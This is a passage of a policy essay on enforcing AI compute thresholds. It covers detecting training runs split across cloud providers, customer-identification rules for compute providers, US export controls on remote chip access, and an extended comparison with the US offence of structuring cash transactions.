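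The readings are useful only if nobody has altered them. A cloud company can collect them from its own hardware, where customers who rent it can't tamper with them. A developer that owns its chips could report false readings or replay old ones. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) addresses this problem by measuring a chip's electricity supply from outside, with a probe that an inspector could own. From five-second recordings of one Nvidia H200, the paper's classifier distinguished training, model use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not seen before.

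Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising the training. They tested their detector on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises, but only 48% to 88% under the fourth. An extra rule raised this to at least 98%, but they wrote that rule with the fourth disguise in mind, so the result does not show how well it would work against a new one. All four disguises slowed the training down. The method requires an inspector to attach equipment in the data centre and probably to monitor it there, and it has not yet been tested on other chips.

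*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a third approach, which is to infer how busy a chip is from its timing and memory behaviour, without trusting the chip or the computer that controls it. This could expose chips that are in use when an operator claims they are idle, but it is less useful for telling whether a busy chip is training a model or serving one.

That distinction is becoming less clear, because generating a model's attempts during reinforcement learning looks much like serving users. AlphaGo Zero's search for moves took almost all its training compute, and Erben and colleagues warn that language model training now relies more on this kind of computation. A classifier that recognises training mainly by its weight updates could miss most of the compute in such a run. Neither of the two tests lists reinforcement learning among its training jobs.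 A company would have to count the chips that generate the attempts together with those that update the weights, and it could link them by looking for data exchanged between them.

### Training that needs little communication

The test for parallel jobs depends on the data they exchange. In ordinary data-parallel training, the chips pool their results after every update, which requires fast, specialised connections. Newer methods let each group of chips work alone for longer and can cut communication by a factor of several hundred. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue that these methods make it significantly more feasible to split a run among cloud companies.

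In distributed training, one organisation coordinates computers at several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. In decentralised training, many contributors supply computers and no central organisation is in control. Decentralised projects had trained models of about 10 billion parameters by 2025, but these performed worse than ordinary models of that size. If such projects grew much larger, they would undermine Seferis and Fist's first assumption, because the chips would no longer belong to a handful of companies.

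Distributed training also has lawful uses. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* finds that distributed training could let Europe combine clusters that are each too small for frontier training.

Seferis and Fist knew of the new methods and still expect to detect parallel jobs. Suppose, for example, that two sites train copies of a 70-billion-parameter model and exchange 140 gigabytes after each of a million updates, for a total of 140 petabytes (140 million gigabytes). If a new method reduces that traffic a thousandfold, the sites still exchange 140 terabytes, which a cloud company that meters traffic will certainly record. Seferis and Fist add that the exchanges would come at regular intervals, and that nobody had shown that the methods work at frontier scale.

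Kryś and colleagues agree that the volume of data and the internet addresses at either end might reveal a split run. But they think it will be hard to detect without information from several cloud companies, and that a developer could probably mask the pattern. This seems right, because customers have many other reasons to move 140 terabytes, such as copying a training dataset or making a backup. The traffic becomes suspicious once someone knows that a second large training job is running at the other end, and neither cloud company can see that from its own records.

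The two sides disagree more about what records will be available than about the technology. Seferis and Fist assume that cloud companies can report large jobs to each other or to a regulator. Kryś and colleagues reply that work on identifying customers and monitoring jobs is progressing too slowly, although they are unsure how often developers would try to split a run this way.

Heim and colleagues also point out that a new generation of models generally takes about ten times as much compute as the last. If lawmakers set the threshold just above existing models, a developer would have to divide the next one among more than ten cloud companies to stay below it at each, which is impractical because few such companies have enough chips. But this assumes that a developer can't use the same company twice without being recognised. The shortage of suitable companies is also little obstacle to dividing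 a model that needs only two or three times the threshold.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail to detect parallel jobs that hardly need to communicate. Researchers have trained the parts of a mixture of experts separately and joined them afterwards, though only at a much smaller scale. The European Commission would count every part, but a detector that relies on traffic would not link the jobs until the developer joined the parts.

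If methods like these advanced far enough, regulators would need information beyond cloud companies' records. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments could monitor smaller clusters, ask internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, or use intelligence agencies. It acknowledges that monitoring smaller clusters would be more difficult and intrusive, and that competent adversaries might evade detection by internet providers. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that regulators must design their rules to detect and prevent illicit distributed training, and recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and memory and compute thresholds for clusters.

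Seferis and Fist would use chips that can prove what work they have done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of those chips were in use.

### Checking the developer's own figures

A regulator can also check whether the compute a developer reports for a declared model is plausible. Erben and colleagues describe several such checks for the EU AI Act.

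The cheapest way to detect a divided run is to compare independent estimates of its compute. The regulator can add an estimate based on electricity to the developer's hardware-based and parameter-based estimates. Suppose a developer declares 2 × 10^24 FLOP and reports that training used 4.3 gigawatt-hours. If each chip draws one kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, the training used 4.3 million chip-hours. Chips rated at 10^15 FLOP per second and running at 40% of that speed would perform about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, about three times the declared total.

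Erben and colleagues would treat a discrepancy of more than tenfold between estimates as evidence that the developer has broken the rules. That threshold is too high for deciding when to ask questions. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a threefold difference already deserves an explanation. A developer can still defeat this check by inventing consistent figures or by leaving the same job out of every estimate.

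Cloud companies' records can expose compute that a developer has left out of its figures, because the developer doesn't produce those records. The EU's main difficulty is getting legal access to them, since about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that developers voluntarily request the records from their cloud companies and submit them as proof. This would help honest developers show that their figures are right, but a dishonest developer using four cloud companies could submit records from only three.

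The records are also less useful when the developer and the cloud company are closely linked or are the same company, as with Google. Outside auditors could partly make up for this. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, propose auditing the computing capacity that cloud companies provide to customers. They designed these audits to enforce export controls and rate them as moderately effective and fairly invasive. To help when the developer and the cloud company are the same, the audits would have to include capacity that a company provides to its own AI teams.

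Another check uses the finished model's test results to estimate how much compute its training probably needed. Erben and colleagues propose this because scaling laws link training compute to performance. A model that has a declared total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP but performs like others trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would prompt further questions. Splitting a run among jobs or companies does not weaken this check, because it relies on capability that the developer wants to keep. The check also applies to models joined from separately trained parts.

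An honest developer can produce the same discrepancy by using better training methods or distillation. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a developer could match last year's 3 × 10^25 FLOP model with 10^25 FLOP today and about 3.3 × 10^24 next year. A regulator would have to keep updating its comparison using recent models whose compute it has confirmed.

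Regulators can make all these checks only if they have a model to examine. To find undeclared models, Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators map large computing clusters and their owners, using company announcements, chip sales and, as a last resort, satellite images or energy data. A regulator can use such a map to decide which companies to question, but not to establish whether jobs at two sites trained the same model. The engineers who ran the jobs know whether they did, and the Act already extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of it.

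## Linking customers and records across institutions

When the company deposited a total of $11,500 at three banks, none of them had a transaction to report, because each bank adds up only its own cash. To find the total, someone would have to recognise the company as the same customer at all three banks and see all three records. US law handles these two tasks separately. Both are also necessary for finding the total when a developer rents chips from several cloud companies.

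### What a bank knows about its customers

When someone opens an account, a US bank collects their name, date of birth, address and an identification number, such as a Social Security number. The identification number is the most useful item for matching records, because people can share a name and addresses change.

People can hide behind a company, so the bank has to ask who owns and runs it. Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026) explains that since 2018 banks have had to identify every individual who directly or indirectly owns at least 25% of a corporate customer, and one individual with significant responsibility for running it. For example, someone who owns 60% of a holding company that owns half of the customer indirectly owns 30% of the customer, so the bank must identify that person. These records let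 a bank notice when two apparently unrelated companies have the same owner and check whether they operate independently.

The 25% test is also a threshold, and owners can stay below it. If five relatives own 20% each, the bank need not identify any of them as an owner and may record only the manager. According to The National Law Review (2026), the bank verifies a named owner's identity but does not establish that they own the company. It may rely on the customer's word about ownership unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on it. A nominee, someone who lends their name to the real owner, can therefore pass the check with a genuine passport.

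On 17 November 2026 FinCEN proposed to make these checks less frequent. The current rule requires banks to identify a company's owners each time it opens an account, but FinCEN has let them skip the repeat checks since February. The proposal would make that relief permanent. A bank would identify the owners when a company opened its first account, and again if the bank learned facts that cast doubt on the earlier information or if its own risk procedures required it. It could take the information from a third party if the customer certified it. The two ownership and control tests would not change. Crowell & Moring's *FinCEN Proposes Changes to the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Rule* (2026) notes that the proposal is not yet in force, and FinCEN is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

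One file per customer is easier to search than a separate form for every account. But each new account also gave the bank an occasion to ask whether the owners had changed, and a bank that asks less often will learn of changes later. A smaller amendment may make matching records harder, because banks could no longer accept an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number as an owner's identifying number. The tax agency issues these numbers mainly to foreigners without a Social Security number. Many of these owners would give a passport number instead, which usually changes when the passport is renewed.

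### Who can see records from several banks

FinCEN keeps the CTRs and SARs from all institutions in one database. Investigators and regulators with FinCEN's permission can search it, but the banks that file the reports cannot. An investigator can add up one person's CTRs from different banks. But the three deposits would have produced no CTRs, so they would appear in the database only if a bank had filed a SAR.

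Section 314 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 provides two other ways to connect records. Under section 314(a), FinCEN sends institutions the names of people investigators reasonably suspect of terrorism or money laundering. Each institution has two weeks to search for accounts from the past 12 months and transactions from the past six, and it reports any match. The investigator then needs a subpoena or similar order to get the records themselves.

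Section 314(b) lets institutions voluntarily share information with each other about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. An institution that registers with FinCEN and follows the conditions is protected from lawsuits over the sharing. It can share the facts that made it suspicious, but it generally can't share the SAR or reveal that it filed one.

| Arrangement | Who sees the information? | What can they see? | What do they miss? |
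|---|---|---|---|
| Customer and ownership checks | One bank | Its own customers and their declared owners | The same customer's accounts elsewhere |
| FinCEN's database | Authorised investigators and regulators | CTRs and SARs from all institutions | Transactions that nobody reported |
| Section 314(a) | Investigators, through FinCEN | Which institutions have dealt with a named suspect | People whom nobody suspects yet |
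| Section 314(b) | Participating institutions | What others know about suspicious customers or transactions | Institutions that stay out, and customers who arouse no suspicion |

None of these arrangements collects and adds up all cash transactions. Each starts from a report or a suspicion, and a single $4,000 deposit gives a bank no reason for either. They work better once one bank notices something odd. If the first bank sees the company deposit $4,000 every day although most of its customers pay by card, it can ask other participating banks about the company, provided it can guess which ones to ask.

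### The ownership registry

A bank that doubts what a corporate customer says about its owners would benefit from an independent list of them. Congress created one in the Corporate Transparency Act, which became law on 1 January 2021 and targeted anonymous shell companies (companies with little or no business of their own). From 2024, companies had to report their owners to FinCEN. This requirement covered tens of millions of companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026).

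In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting its owners. FinCEN estimated that this reduced the number of companies covered from more than 32 million to about 20,000, according to Mayer Brown's *End Of The Road* (2025). On 11 August 2026, FinCEN made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete the information that US persons had already reported. Foreign companies registered to do business in a US state must still report, but only their foreign owners.

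Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October to overturn the exemption and stop the deletion. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether FinCEN has started the deletion. The National Law Review's *FinCEN Finalizes Corporate Transparency Act Rollback* (2026) points out that banks have to rely on their own checks for now. Those checks largely depend on what the customer tells them.

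Foreign banks are another gap. A US bank does not count cash that its customer deposits at an unrelated bank abroad, and section 314(b) does not let it ask that bank directly. FinCEN can request information from its foreign counterparts, most of which belong to the Egmont Group, a network of 166 financial intelligence units. What they can provide depends on what their country's law required the bank to record. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets common standards to narrow the differences between national laws and publishes a list of countries that fall seriously short of those standards.

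### Egan and Heim's scheme for cloud companies

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed extending know-your-customer (KYC) duties from banking to companies that rent out AI chips. The scheme would cover any provider with enough chips for a customer to exceed a set number of operations. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the number used to train the leading models of the time, such as GPT-4, and adjusting it regularly.

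Egan and Heim propose that providers estimate each customer's operations from billing records and get warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, those warnings would come at 5 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the identity checks would lose access.

Before then, the provider would have to record:

- the company's name, legal form, registered office, directors and senior managers
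- the identity of its beneficial owners, using the 25% ownership test and a broader test of control than banks apply
- the general purpose of the computing, and anyone to whom the customer sublets it
- large changes in use, such as a pattern that looks like training from a customer who had announced something else.

It would check the identity information against government registries, which is harder now that US companies no longer have to report their owners to FinCEN.

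The provider would report only customers who matched a government-defined high-risk profile. Possible signs include being on a US sanctions or export control list, strong links to a country of concern, unexplained funding, or a request for far more compute than leading models normally need. This makes the scheme more like SARs than CTRs. A well-known American developer could exceed the threshold without appearing in any report, so the government would not get a full list of large customers to compare with developers' own declarations. To enforce a compute threshold, it would also need a routine report on every large customer.

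The total also differs from the training compute of one model. Egan and Heim note that, because of experiments and repeated attempts, a developer may use two to four times as much compute as the final training run. A model that took 4 × 10^25 FLOP could thus bring its developer's total to between 8 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26. The rule needs a time limit too, because a customer that continuously ran 2,000 chips at 40% of their rated speed of 10^15 FLOP per second each would reach 10^26 operations after four years, even if all its projects were small. These totals are good enough for deciding whose identity to check, but they don't show who has trained a frontier model.

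### The US attempts to require customer checks

To guard against cyberattacks, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department in January 2021 to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 extended this effort to AI in October 2023. According to *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), the order told the department to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their services to train a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The initial threshold was 10^26 operations. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would also have to identify their customers.

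In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that combined the identity checks with the reports on AI training. A year later Trump revoked Biden's order, which had called for the training reports, but left his own 2021 order in place. The department does not appear to have issued a final version of the rule. The proposed rule would not have covered American customers, whom Heim and colleagues also wanted cloud companies to record and verify.

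The newest official step is an export control rule. Since 2009, BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that restricts chip exports, had held that renting out computing power was not an export, as The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts. Chinese companies could therefore rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy. On 19 November 2026, BIS put into effect an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), to restrict such rentals.

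Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The requirement applies above a combined processing score of 12 million, or about 760 H100 chips. Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days to obtain a licence.

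The limit applies to computing capacity, so it works like a rate limit. At 16-bit precision, a common number format for training, a score of 12 million corresponds to 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, close to the 9 × 10^17 in the earlier example of Seferis and Fist's method. Chips running at 40% of the permitted speed would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. BIS can catch a large project long before its total operations reach an AI law's threshold, but the limit also covers many customers who will never reach that threshold.

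The rule adds capacity together more broadly than a CTR adds cash. The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains that the rule counts the capacity available to all restricted companies together, across linked data centres. The total is the same whether or not two Chinese customers of one data centre share an owner, so nobody has to check. The data centre still has to recognise each of them as restricted. The total excludes capacity at unrelated data centres, much as a CTR excludes cash at another bank.

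BIS is also clearer than the cash rule about what counts as knowledge. Its definition includes awareness that something is highly probable, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers have to ask whether a data centre's customers are restricted companies, and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) summarises this as a duty to know the customer's customer.

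The case of Megaspeed shows why BIS wants suppliers to look that far. The Singapore company rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and US authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later. A chip maker's sales records can show where the chips were supposed to go, but not who logs in to use them.

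Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access itself, instead of only the chips that make it possible. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). It had not become law by early December, when The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported that several lawmakers wanted to attach it and other chip bills to the annual defence bill. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

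The BIS rule is meant to keep computing power from particular countries. It does not require cloud companies to tell a safety regulator how much compute American or European developers have used. The compute laws still rely on these developers' own counts.

### Pooling records without revealing customers

Pooling records should be easier for compute than for cash. The United States has thousands of banks and credit unions, but only about a dozen companies own data centres that could deliver enough compute for a frontier model, according to researchers interviewed for Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*. There are also few large customers. A regulator could collect each large customer's total compute use from every provider without waiting for something suspicious, which would be much harder to do for all the cash deposits in a country.

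The main objection is confidentiality, because the size of an order can reveal a developer's plans and some cloud companies sell competing models. Egan and Heim add that US antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other, so they propose that the government issue guidance or Congress provide legal protection. They see a hopeful precedent in the US authorities' statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

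Private set intersection would limit what providers learn from each other. Two companies encode their customer lists and run a joint calculation that reveals only the customers on both. Heim and Egan suggest using it to check whether customers close to the threshold also use a lot of compute elsewhere. How well the method works depends on the minimum compute use that puts a customer on a list. If that minimum were 50% of the threshold, a developer that split a threshold-sized training run equally among three providers would not be on any list. When at most 12 companies can supply the compute, at least one must supply a twelfth of the total or more. For a threshold of 10^26 operations, the minimum should therefore be about 8 × 10^24.

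Providers could instead report to a regulator, using coded identifiers and rounded totals. Seferis and Fist's method already assumes coded identifiers. Suppose a developer uses 4.2 × 10^25 operations at one provider, 3.9 × 10^25 at a second and 3.3 × 10^25 at a third. Each provider rounds its figure to the nearest 10^25 and reports it with the developer's code. The regulator adds 4 × 10^25, 4 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 to get 1.1 × 10^26, close to the true total of 1.14 × 10^26, and only then asks for the developer's name.

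Rounding reduces accuracy only slightly. With three reports, the true total can be up to 1.5 × 10^25 higher than the reported sum, so the regulator should start asking questions when the reported sum reaches 9 × 10^25. Amounts that round to zero are each less than 5 × 10^24, so even 12 of them add up to less than 6 × 10^25.

The codes are harder to get right. All providers have to derive the same code for the same customer, for example from a tax number. If they used a public formula, anyone could run every possible nine-digit number through it and match the results to the codes, so the formula needs a secret key. The code should also refer to the ultimate parent company, or two subsidiaries would look like separate customers. Nominees and false ownership statements could still hide the parent. Coded reports also protect frontier developers less than ordinary customers, because so few companies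 buy compute on this scale that a regulator could probably guess who was behind the largest totals.

Heim and Egan also propose that cloud companies tell the Commerce Department every six months how much compute they have contracted to each region. These totals would not include customers' names and could show a sudden rise in small orders from one country. They are too coarse to link two jobs to the same developer, because an increase of 10^26 operations could come from one developer or from a thousand.

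Any such arrangement also has to work across borders. Egan and Heim cite estimates that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts. American technology companies own most of them, which gives the US government some power over data centres abroad, and BIS can regulate foreign owners through the chips they buy. European regulators have no comparable power over the chip supply. Egan and Heim propose an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, partly because customers could otherwise move to countries with weaker customer checks.

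### When the developer owns the data centre

Bank reporting works because the customer and the institution are usually separate. The bank may value the customer's business, but it has its own records and faces penalties if it fails to report. By contrast, Heim and colleagues observe that the most advanced AI research takes place at the largest cloud companies or in close partnership with them. Google trains models in its own data centres. OpenAI has depended on Microsoft, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google, and these cloud companies also invested in the developers they supply.

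A cloud company that has invested in its customer still has separate staff and invoices, so its records can still be used to check the developer's. But it gains if the model succeeds and would lose if a regulator delayed the model. When the developer owns the chips, there may not even be an invoice, and in a KYC check the company would only be verifying its own identity.

Heim and colleagues would not let a company escape the duties by describing its computing as internal. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies keep records of their own AI computing, though they think this needs more research. These records would come from the company whose total is in question, but they would at least give an inspector something to examine and make it riskier for staff to falsify the total later.

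Chip sellers are more independent, and BIS has now given them some of the duties of a bank. From their records, a regulator can estimate how much computing a developer could have done. If a company bought 100,000 chips rated at 10^15 FLOP per second and ran them at 40% of that speed for a year, the chips would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. That is enough to train 12 models at the American threshold, or several hundred small ones. To find out which the company trained, the regulator would need its internal job records and some way to check them, such as an auditor who can compare them with the data centre's electricity use.

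## The offence of structuring, and whether compute law needs one

US law requires banks to aggregate cash transactions, and it also punishes customers who split transactions to avoid a report. Congress created that offence in 1986, sixteen years after the Bank Secrecy Act. Until then only banks had a duty to report, and federal appeals courts disagreed on whether a customer who kept a bank from reporting had broken any law.

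### A duty that belonged to the bank

On 13 November 1980, Theodore Anzalone bought three checks from the Haymarket Cooperative Bank in Boston. They cost more than $25,000 in total, but none exceeded $10,000. By 1 December he had bought nine more, each below $10,000, for another $75,000. The bank filed no reports. Prosecutors charged Anzalone with concealing a material fact from the government and with causing the bank to break the reporting law. A jury convicted him, but the First Circuit, the appeals court for most of New England, reversed the conviction in *United States v. Theodore V. Anzalone* (1985).

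Congress had allowed the Treasury to demand reports from anyone who took part in a large cash transaction, but the Treasury had demanded them only from financial institutions. A customer who read the rules would conclude that he had nothing to report. Concealment was a crime only if the person had a duty to disclose, and Anzalone had none. In the court's view, he also had not caused the bank to commit a crime, because the bank did not know the purchases were connected.

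The court also held that the conviction violated the constitutional requirement of fair warning. It cited a 1981 report to Congress by the Comptroller General, the head of the federal audit office. According to that report, the Treasury had known of flaws in its rules since 1975, and a 1980 revision still did not address customers who split transactions. The First Circuit wrote that if the government wanted customers to report such transactions, it should "require so in plain language".

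Two years earlier, the appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama had reached the opposite result in *United States v. Tobon-Builes*. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the defendant was charged with concealing about $185,200 in cash by buying some 21 cashier's checks, each for less than $10,000. (A bank sells cashier's checks and pays them from its own funds.) He used several names, some of them false. He too argued that he had no duty to report, but the court upheld his conviction.

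The government's theory relied on a general federal statute under which a person who commits an offence through an innocent intermediary is as guilty as one who commits it directly. On this theory, a customer whose trick made a bank fail to file a report was responsible for the failure. The Department of Justice's April 1988 brief, *Carlos Lafaurie, Petitioner v. United States of America*, cited decisions from four appeals courts that accepted this theory and four that rejected it.

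Judge Bailey Aldrich, who agreed with the result in *Anzalone*, distinguished more clearly than either side had between hiding facts from a bank that has a duty to report and preventing that duty from arising. On 13 November, Anzalone bought one check at one branch and two from different tellers at another, so the bank's total for the day exceeded $10,000 and it had to report. Someone who splits his purchases on such a day hides facts the bank needs for its report. On the other days, he bought a single check for less than $10,000, so the bank had nothing to report. Aldrich could not see why anyone should go to jail for keeping a duty from arising.

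On this reasoning, the theory about innocent intermediaries could at most apply to a customer who split a sum at one bank on one day. When the company split $11,500 among three banks or over three days, no bank failed to do anything the law required, so Congress needed a new offence to cover those cases.

### The new offence and the dispute over knowledge

Congress added section 5324 to Title 31 of the US Code in the Money Laundering Control Act of October 1986. Two of its prohibitions built on *Tobon-Builes*. They bar anyone trying to evade the reporting rules from causing a bank to miss a required report or to file one with a material omission or misstatement. The third prohibition covers structuring itself, and committees in both houses said it would apply whether or not any individual transaction was reportable. The Senate committee's example was a person who uses $18,000 to buy two $9,000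 cashier's checks, at two banks or on two days, so that no bank has to report.

The offence protects the government's access to information. The Department of Justice (2018) told Congress that structuring deprives the government of valuable information about how people use the financial system and about possible crimes. The government loses this information whether the cash came from drugs or from a legal bet, which is why the law did not require prosecutors to prove that the money came from a crime.

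The first structuring case to reach the Supreme Court began in October 1988, when Waldemar Ratzlaf ran up a debt of $160,000 playing blackjack at a casino in Reno. A week later he came back with $100,000 in cash. A casino official told him that the casino had to report cash payments above $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check without a report. The casino lent him a limousine and sent an employee with him to nearby banks. The banks had the same reporting duty, so he bought checks for $9,500 each. At some banks he and his wife tried to buy two, learned that the bank would file a report, and cancelled. He paid $76,000 of his debt with eight of the checks.

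A jury convicted Ratzlaf of structuring, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. At the time, the penalty applied only to people who broke the law "willfully". The majority held that prosecutors therefore had to prove that Ratzlaf knew of the banks' duty to report, meant to avoid the report, and knew that structuring was illegal. It reasoned that section 5324 already required a purpose to evade, so "willfully" would add nothing if it meant only that.

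Justice Ginsburg, writing for the majority, also wrote that not everyone who structures has an obviously bad motive. A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week, instead of a larger sum once, to reduce her risk of a tax audit. Someone else might fear that reports would attract burglars, or want to hide his wealth from a former spouse. Ginsburg cited an 1873 case in which the Court said that a man could lawfully avoid a two-cent tax on checks of $20 or more by paying a $20 debt with two $10 checks.

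Justice Blackmun replied for the minority that a person who splits tens of thousands of dollars to avoid a bank's report already knows that the law regulates such transactions, and so can hardly complain of having no warning. The tax example is also weaker than it looks, because a person who writes two $10 checks avoids a tax that applies only to larger checks, whereas Ratzlaf still carried out $76,000 of transactions and kept the government from learning about them.

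After the ruling, the government had to drop many pending cases because investigators had rarely collected evidence that suspects knew structuring was illegal, according to *2033. Structuring*, a chapter of the Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors. Courts applied the ruling retroactively, and people with old convictions petitioned to overturn them. Congress removed the word "willfully" for this offence effective 23 September 1994, about eight months after the decision.

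### What prosecutors have to prove now

The current statute, *31 USC 5324*, and the matching regulation, the eCFR's *§ 1010.314 Structured transactions*, prohibit structuring, attempting it and assisting in it. The regulation uses the definition of structuring in 31 CFR 1010.100(xx), which FFIEC reproduces for bank examiners. Together, these provisions set out the following elements of the offence.

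| Element | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The person acted to evade a required report or record. He must have known that the bank had a reporting duty, but need not have known that structuring is a crime |
| Amount | Any amount of cash |
| Place | One or more institutions |
| Time | One or more days |
| Participants | A person acting alone, with others or on their behalf. Helpers are liable if they share the purpose |
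| Completion | An attempt is enough |
| Source of the money | Irrelevant to guilt, so lawful money is no defence |

Purpose is therefore almost the only thing that limits the offence. Every other row makes the offence broader, and without the first row it would cover anyone who uses cash. Besides the rule for banks, the statute has provisions that extend the offence to businesses such as car dealers, which must also report large cash payments, and to people who carry cash across the border.

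A person convicted of structuring faces up to five years in prison. The maximum sentence rises to ten years and the maximum fine doubles if the person breaks another US law at the same time or structures as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months. The government can also seize the money, even from a lawful business.

### Dennis Hastert's withdrawals

In 2010 Dennis Hastert, a former Speaker of the US House of Representatives, agreed to pay $3.5 million to someone he had known for most of that person's life, to compensate for misconduct several decades earlier and keep it secret. The Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement*, in which he admitted structuring, describes what he did next.

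Between June 2010 and April 2012, Hastert made 15 cash withdrawals of $50,000 each from accounts at three banks. Each withdrawal was five times the reporting threshold, and he did not try to split any of them. A compliance officer preparing for an unrelated examination noticed seven of these withdrawals at one branch, according to the prosecutors' *Hastert Sentencing Argument* (2016). In April 2012 a teller supervisor told Hastert that the bank needed to understand the transactions and gave him a pamphlet about its duty to report cash.

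In July 2012 he began withdrawing less than $10,000 at a time. By December 2014 he had taken out $952,000 from four banks in at least 106 withdrawals, averaging about $9,000 each. He still handed over the cash in blocks of $50,000, and later $100,000. Each $50,000 block now took about six withdrawals instead of one.

The change in July 2012 is the best evidence of purpose. Hastert began making smaller withdrawals soon after he learned what a larger one would trigger, while the recipient, the debt and the size of the payments stayed the same. The record of someone who had always withdrawn $9,000 every week or so would be much more ambiguous.

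Investigators still could not tell from the pattern why he needed the money. According to the Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. John Dennis Hastert*, they considered whether he was hiding past misconduct, paying an extortionist, or using the cash for something that involved neither crime nor misconduct. When FBI agents interviewed him in December 2014, he said he was keeping the cash because he did not feel safe with the banking system. This was false, and he was charged separately for saying it.

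Hastert pleaded guilty to structuring, and the government agreed to drop the false-statement charge after sentencing. He admitted that he had kept the withdrawals small to hide the agreement, so no jury had to decide whether the pattern of withdrawals proved his purpose.

The maximum sentence was five years, but the advisory guidelines suggested no more than six months, partly because they are lenient when the money is lawful. The judge sentenced the defendant to 15 months. In the Department of Justice's *Statement by the United States Attorney's Office*, prosecutors said they had sought to hold him accountable for whichever of his crimes they could still prosecute. A purpose-based offence can thus substitute for charges that the government cannot bring, which makes it more useful to prosecutors and easier to overuse.

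### What the AI laws punish

The compute laws punish developers for failing to meet duties and for certain false statements. Their penalty provisions do not make it an offence to split training in order to avoid the threshold. The table compares them with the structuring offence and with US export controls, which do prohibit evasion.

| Law | What can lead to a penalty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
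| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Intentional or negligent breach of a provider's duties, including notification; incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request for information; refusing access to a model for evaluation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | A large frontier developer's failure to publish or send a required document or report an incident; prohibited false statements; breaking its own safety framework | $1 million per violation |
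| New York RAISE Act | A large frontier developer's failure to file required reports; false statements | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| US export controls | Wilful violations, including acts intended to evade the rules | 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation |
| 31 U.S.C. 5324 | Structuring, attempting it or assisting in it | 5 years in prison, or 10 in aggravated cases, and a fine |

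The duties in Illinois's SB 315 likewise depend on a model's total training compute, whatever the developer's reason for dividing the work.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP split across three accounts and does not notify the European Commission. The Commission can fine it for the missing notification without having to show that the developer used three accounts to hide anything. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion and €15 million for one with a turnover of €100 million.

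The American fines are much smaller. The Commission estimated in 2024 that training with 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions of euros, so a run ten times larger could cost hundreds of millions at similar prices. A single $1 million penalty would be less than 1% of that cost. A developer that hid a model would probably commit several violations, but even ten penalties would be small compared with the cost of training.

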